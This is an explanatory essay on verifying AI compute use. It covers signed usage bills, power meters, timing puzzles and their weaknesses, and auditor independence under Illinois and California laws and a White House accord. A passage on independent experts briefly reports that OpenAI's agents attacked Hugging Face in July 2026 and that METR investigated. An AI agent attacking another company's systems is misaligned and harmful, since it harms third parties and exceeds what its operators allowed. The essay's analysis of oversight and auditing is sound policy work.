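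TokenProv added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing to each request while the customer waited. Across five models, the servers handled between 94.4% and 107.4% as many tokens as they did without it. Figures above 100% must be partly noise, since extra checks don't make a model faster, but the average slowdown was evidently small. Each request left about 140 kilobytes of evidence, so a service with a million requests a day would have to store around 140 gigabytes daily.

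Providers can attach a cryptographic proof that the charge follows from the recorded usage. Creating a proof took about 150 milliseconds per call, and checking it took 15 milliseconds. If the provider waits until an audit to create the proofs, a request with eight calls needs less than 9 milliseconds of immediate processing instead of 1.2 seconds. The tested proofs covered the arithmetic of the bill and some links between records. They did not show that the provider ran the whole model correctly, and proving that would take far more computation.

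Du and colleagues then attacked TokenProv with 1,600 fraudulent queries that carried valid signatures, and it rejected them all. A simpler scheme that only authenticated individual records accepted the first false query in each of 100 attempts, but one that also matched the records against each other did as well as TokenProv. Most of the protection against these attacks therefore came from comparing records, which is encouraging for a regulator that wants a simple scheme.

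These bills are designed to prevent over-counting, and customers have a reason to help because they don't want to pay for tokens they didn't use. A cap on compute needs protection against under-counting, because the customer behind a forbidden run would gain from a low figure, and so might the provider. When Du and colleagues had the broker and provider collude, the signed copy kept by the customer's software exposed the collusion in all 500 trials. When the customer's software helped the broker hide a call, the audit found nothing wrong in any of the 500 trials. The result was the same when all three parties gave the same false account.

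A verifier can still use receipts from customers who have no part in the fraud, much as an Austrian tax inspector can use a shopper's copy to find a sale missing from the shop's records. An AI company that uses its own data centre has no independent customer, so a regulator would have to rely on traffic or capacity.

### The old ways of cheating, tried on the new meters

The table shows how well each design addresses three weaknesses exposed in other industries. The entries are judgements based on how the designs work, since nobody has tested most of the designs against a real operator.

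| Design | Can the operator recognise the test? | Does the operator control the instrument? | What about chips outside the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed logs | Not if the verifier picks records after receiving the hash | Yes, it writes the original record | Missed |
| Re-execution | Not if the verifier picks jobs after receiving the hash | No, trusted machines repeat the work | Missed |
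| Traffic fingerprints | There is no separate test, because the device hashes everything | Partly: both sides can check the device, but the operator runs the building | Missed, unless they use the same connection |
| Timing puzzles | Yes, once a puzzle arrives | Yes, but the chip's speed limits what it can fake | Missed |
| Power meter | Readings are continuous | No, if the verifier secures the meter | Missed, unless they share the power supply |
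| Meter beside the chip | Readings are continuous | No, while the case and keys hold | Missed |
| Verifiable bills | Not if the auditor picks requests after billing | Yes, if the customer's software joins in | Missed |

Timing puzzles are the closest parallel to Volkswagen's emissions test, because a chip has to know it has received a puzzle in order to solve it. Software could then set other work aside until it had replied. Frequent, unpredictable puzzles would make these interruptions more disruptive, but they would also use more of an honest operator's computing time. A continuous meter avoids this problem because it has no test mode for the software to detect.

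Continuous meters still break down, and an operator could break one on purpose. The remedy, as with lost utilisation logs, is to count the missing hours at full speed. If 100 of the 10,000 accelerators in the example had no valid readings for a month, that would add 5.2 × 10²³ operations, or about 2% of the facility's monthly total of 2.6 × 10²⁵. An honest operator could tolerate that, but one whose meters kept failing would soon reach its limit.

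An instrument is hardest to secure when the operator owns the building. The IAEA can take its seals back to Vienna to examine them, but nobody could send every accelerator away for examination. Using several instruments that fail in different ways seems more realistic. An operator that defeated the meter beside a chip would still have to explain the facility's electricity use and network traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* favours such redundancy, but expects that operators could get around the technical checks until researchers solve a long list of problems. In the meantime, it suggests whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need no new technology.

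The last column shows the weakest results. A working chip at an undeclared site would never face these checks, though almost any of them would expose a replica like those alleged in the Super Micro case, because a replica can't compute. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave undeclared hardware to others. Scher and Thiergart think it's more reliable to follow chips from the factory than to search for secret data centres, partly because many small sites can now train a model together. A verifier would need a list of accelerators from the firms that make them, and would have to ask the operator about every one without a reporting meter.

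## Who would audit a compute operator, and how independent would they be?

A verifier needs people to choose which records to re-run, examine the cases around the chips and compare an operator's inventory with the chip makers' deliveries. The new state laws on AI audits and the White House accord of September 2026 cover how AI developers manage the risks of their models, and don't assign anyone these tasks. But they do show whom an American government would probably turn to for auditing compute records, and on what terms.

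### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI but don't require such an audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

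The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, which are mainly to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls. The Act does not require an audit of usage records. The Act applies to whoever trains a model, so it does not cover a company that only rents out chips or buildings.

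Compute matters only for deciding who is covered. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and a large developer is one that had annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue. The facility in the earlier example performs about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations a month at 50% utilisation, so a training run that filled it would pass the threshold in just under four months. If the developer claimed 25% utilisation, a four-month run would appear to have used 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about half the threshold. The developer would then seem exempt and could avoid hiring an auditor who might discover the false figure. Developers must also register with the state, but the registration covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not compute. A less well-known developer might therefore pass as being below the threshold, though a famous one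 hardly could.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee can't depend on the findings, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. But the Act doesn't limit how long an auditor may serve or require the developer to give a reason for replacing one, so the developer could drop a strict auditor the next year. The threat of being replaced also helped to corrupt Gujarat's audit market.

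The developer, not the auditor, faces the penalties, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. Even if detection were certain, the fine alone would not deter a first violation worth more than $1 million to the developer, though bad publicity might.

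### California certifies auditors without requiring audits

California's SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria, by the start of 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A designated organisation may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as the fees don't depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for reasons including conflicts of interest and misleading audit reports.

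A companion law, AB 1405, covers anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law. Starting in January 2029, only registered auditors may sell these audits. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

Lawmakers weakened some protections against capture as they revised the bills. An earlier version of AB 1405 banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, according to the official digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can therefore negotiate a job as soon as their work on the audit ends, and may go easy on a client in the hope of an offer. An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a state commission to write minimum and advanced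 standards for audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In the final law, the agency identifies existing standards with the help of working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies.

Under an early draft of SB 813, a developer sued over harm from a certified model would have started with a presumption that it had taken reasonable care (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026)). Developers would have had a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier, since even a lenient certifier's certificate would have given them this protection. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it, which probably reduces that incentive.

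### Promises in Washington

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An independent committee of its board receives the reports.

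The accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Its controls concern how models behave, not where chips are or what they do. Had they covered chips, Nvidia's signature could have helped with checking compute, since a verifier would need delivery lists from chip makers.

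Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to accepting embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works inside a company for months is harder to prepare for than one who visits once a year. Embedded evaluators could also look at compute records if the company let them. But they may come to see its staff as colleagues, as company auditors sometimes do, and because the arrangement is voluntary, the company can end it.

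The federal government has gone further on testing models than on auditing companies. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 asks for a month of access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026)). Such tests examine a finished model and don't check the compute that went into it. A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", would have the government license and oversee verification organisations (DLA Piper, 2026), but developers would still choose among them. Illinois would let a developer comply through an equivalent federal scheme only if it required independent audits at least as strict as the state's own.

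### The arrangements compared

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover compute use? | No, compute only decides which developers are covered | No | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The company |
| Who pays? | The developer, whatever the result | The developer, whatever the result | Presumably the company |
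| Who re-checks the work? | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely, but the state can investigate complaints | Nobody outside the company |
| What happens to an auditor who is wrong? | No penalty in the Act | Possible loss of designation or registration, and referral to the attorney general | No penalty |
| What may the auditor see? | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | SB 813 grants no right of access | Up to the company |
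| Who sees the result? | The public, in redacted form, within 30 days | The client, while the state receives yearly reports on a designated auditor's methods | A committee of the board |

Illinois has the strongest rules on access and publication, and California the strongest on misconduct. A state that combined both sets of rules would still have no equivalent of the PCAOB's inspections or Gujarat's back-checks. California's complaint system depends on someone noticing a bad audit and reporting it, and a client has no reason to report a lenient one.

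Repeating part of an audit would be easier for compute records than for safety practices. Two honest experts could disagree about whether a developer's risk framework is adequate, so a second opinion might not show that the first auditor was captured. They should agree on whether 10,000 accelerators are in the building and whether re-running a committed job gives the recorded output. A compute audit could therefore link an auditor's pay to accuracy, which would be hard to do fairly with safety audits in Illinois.

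### Whistleblowers and staff interviews

Staff can also expose a false declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work among its six layers of verification. All three could help detect undeclared data centres, which the proposed meters would miss. For example, an electrician who wired a secret site would know about it even if all the records from the declared site were true.

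The proposed whistleblower programmes would be narrow and non-public, so employees could report a violation through a protected channel without publishing the company's secrets. How well this works depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knows about a forbidden training run had a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be about 10% if five people know, 45% if 30 know and 98% if 200 know.

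It is optimistic to assume that employees decide independently whether to report misconduct, because colleagues share the same employer, fears and excuses. Kobe Steel's false certificates stayed secret for decades, and Southern Water's employees took their concerns about Eastchurch to their managers. Even when many people are involved, the regulator may not receive a report.

Existing legal protection would only partly cover someone who reported false compute records:

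- **Illinois** protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act to the authorities, and developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. A data-centre technician probably falls outside this group, but the state's general Whistleblower Act now also forbids retaliation against people who report breaches in good faith. Falsifying usage records is not in itself a breach, though hiding a training run to escape the Act would be.
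- **California** lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Illinois AI law gives them no such right of its own.
- **New York** has no whistleblower provisions in its frontier AI law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

A compute rule would need to protect anyone who could see a violation, including contractors and the building owner's staff, and state that they may report false usage records.

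A verifier might look for inconsistencies by separately asking three technicians which halls were busy in a given week, then comparing their answers with the operator's committed records. This would work best if the verifier chose whom to interview and managers stayed out of the room. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers better lie-detection technology as a possible aid but warns that governments could abuse it. Without such technology, interviews may not catch staff who lie well.

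The paper argues that each of the six layers could verify compliance on its own if fully implemented. That seems too optimistic for the layers that rely on people, since the paper calls their effectiveness unclear. It is a working paper based on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, not on trials.

### Secrecy

Developers worry that auditors will leak model designs, and cloud providers worry that auditors will reveal who their customers are. Illinois lets a developer restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials, and require auditors to work on its premises. These are reasonable precautions against theft, but they make the audit harder to re-check. A second auditor would have to go to the same premises and trust that the developer had kept the same documents. If the first auditor took away a cryptographic commitment to the documents, the second could check that they had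 not changed.

Compute audits also require auditors to see less secret information than safety audits do, because an auditor can check committed records and have trusted machines re-run jobs without seeing the model. Customers' names are harder to hide, because an auditor has to know who a customer is to check whether it is a front company.

### Too few independent experts

Illinois requires audit firms to have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Many of these people have presumably worked for the developers or hope to. The audit report must list the staff involved and any conflicts of interest, but the ban on financial interests mentions only the developer and the auditor, not the auditor's individual employees.

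An auditor can also depend on a company for the tools used to investigate it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's work used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack (*California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office). This doesn't show that its findings were biased, but an investigator who can't work without the company's free credits has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and a model may miss problems that it shares with other models in its family.

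Part of the shortage of independent auditors matters less for compute records, because engineers and accountants can count accelerators, test seals and read power meters, and most of them have never worked for an AI developer. Gujarat's back-checkers came from ordinary engineering colleges. Specialists would still have to check whether a job was what the operator said it was.

### Cost

The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told California's legislature that AI auditing was still developing and that audits were costly, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of AB 1405. The state agency estimated that running the July 2025 version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *AB 1405*, 2025).

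Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. METR's investigation used $400,000 in credits, not counting staff time, which is 0.08% of the revenue at which the Illinois audit becomes compulsory. Small data centres would find a yearly audit much harder to afford, which is a reason to exempt facilities too small to matter.

An auditor's independence depends more on who pays it than on how much it is paid. Illinois charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its law. Legislators could extend that fee to cover auditors, so that developers would still bear the cost but no longer pay their own auditors directly.

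### Rival states

Under an international agreement, the state itself may be helping the operator to cheat, a problem that an American audit law can't solve. Neither China nor the United States would trust an auditor licensed in the other country. Whistleblowers would also be in more danger, since the state could punish them as traitors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines ways to protect them from state suppression, but a government has far more power than an employer to find the source of a leak.

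The paper's main answer is equipment that both sides have inspected, such as network taps and small computing clusters that they secure together. Each side would then have to trust its own inspection, but not the other side's auditors. States also have intelligence agencies, which need no permission from the country they are watching. Outsiders can't easily check these agencies' findings, so a state that accuses a rival on secret evidence may not persuade neutral countries.

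A state could also refuse to admit inspectors. The paper notes that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation, and that other states could presume the refusing state was hiding a more serious one, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The American chimney rules treat missing data in a similar way. Refusal would still be tempting if the penalty were small, or if a state expected its rivals to refuse too. Verification can also harm honest states by exposing sensitive information and concentrating power in whoever runs it. The paper therefore suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.
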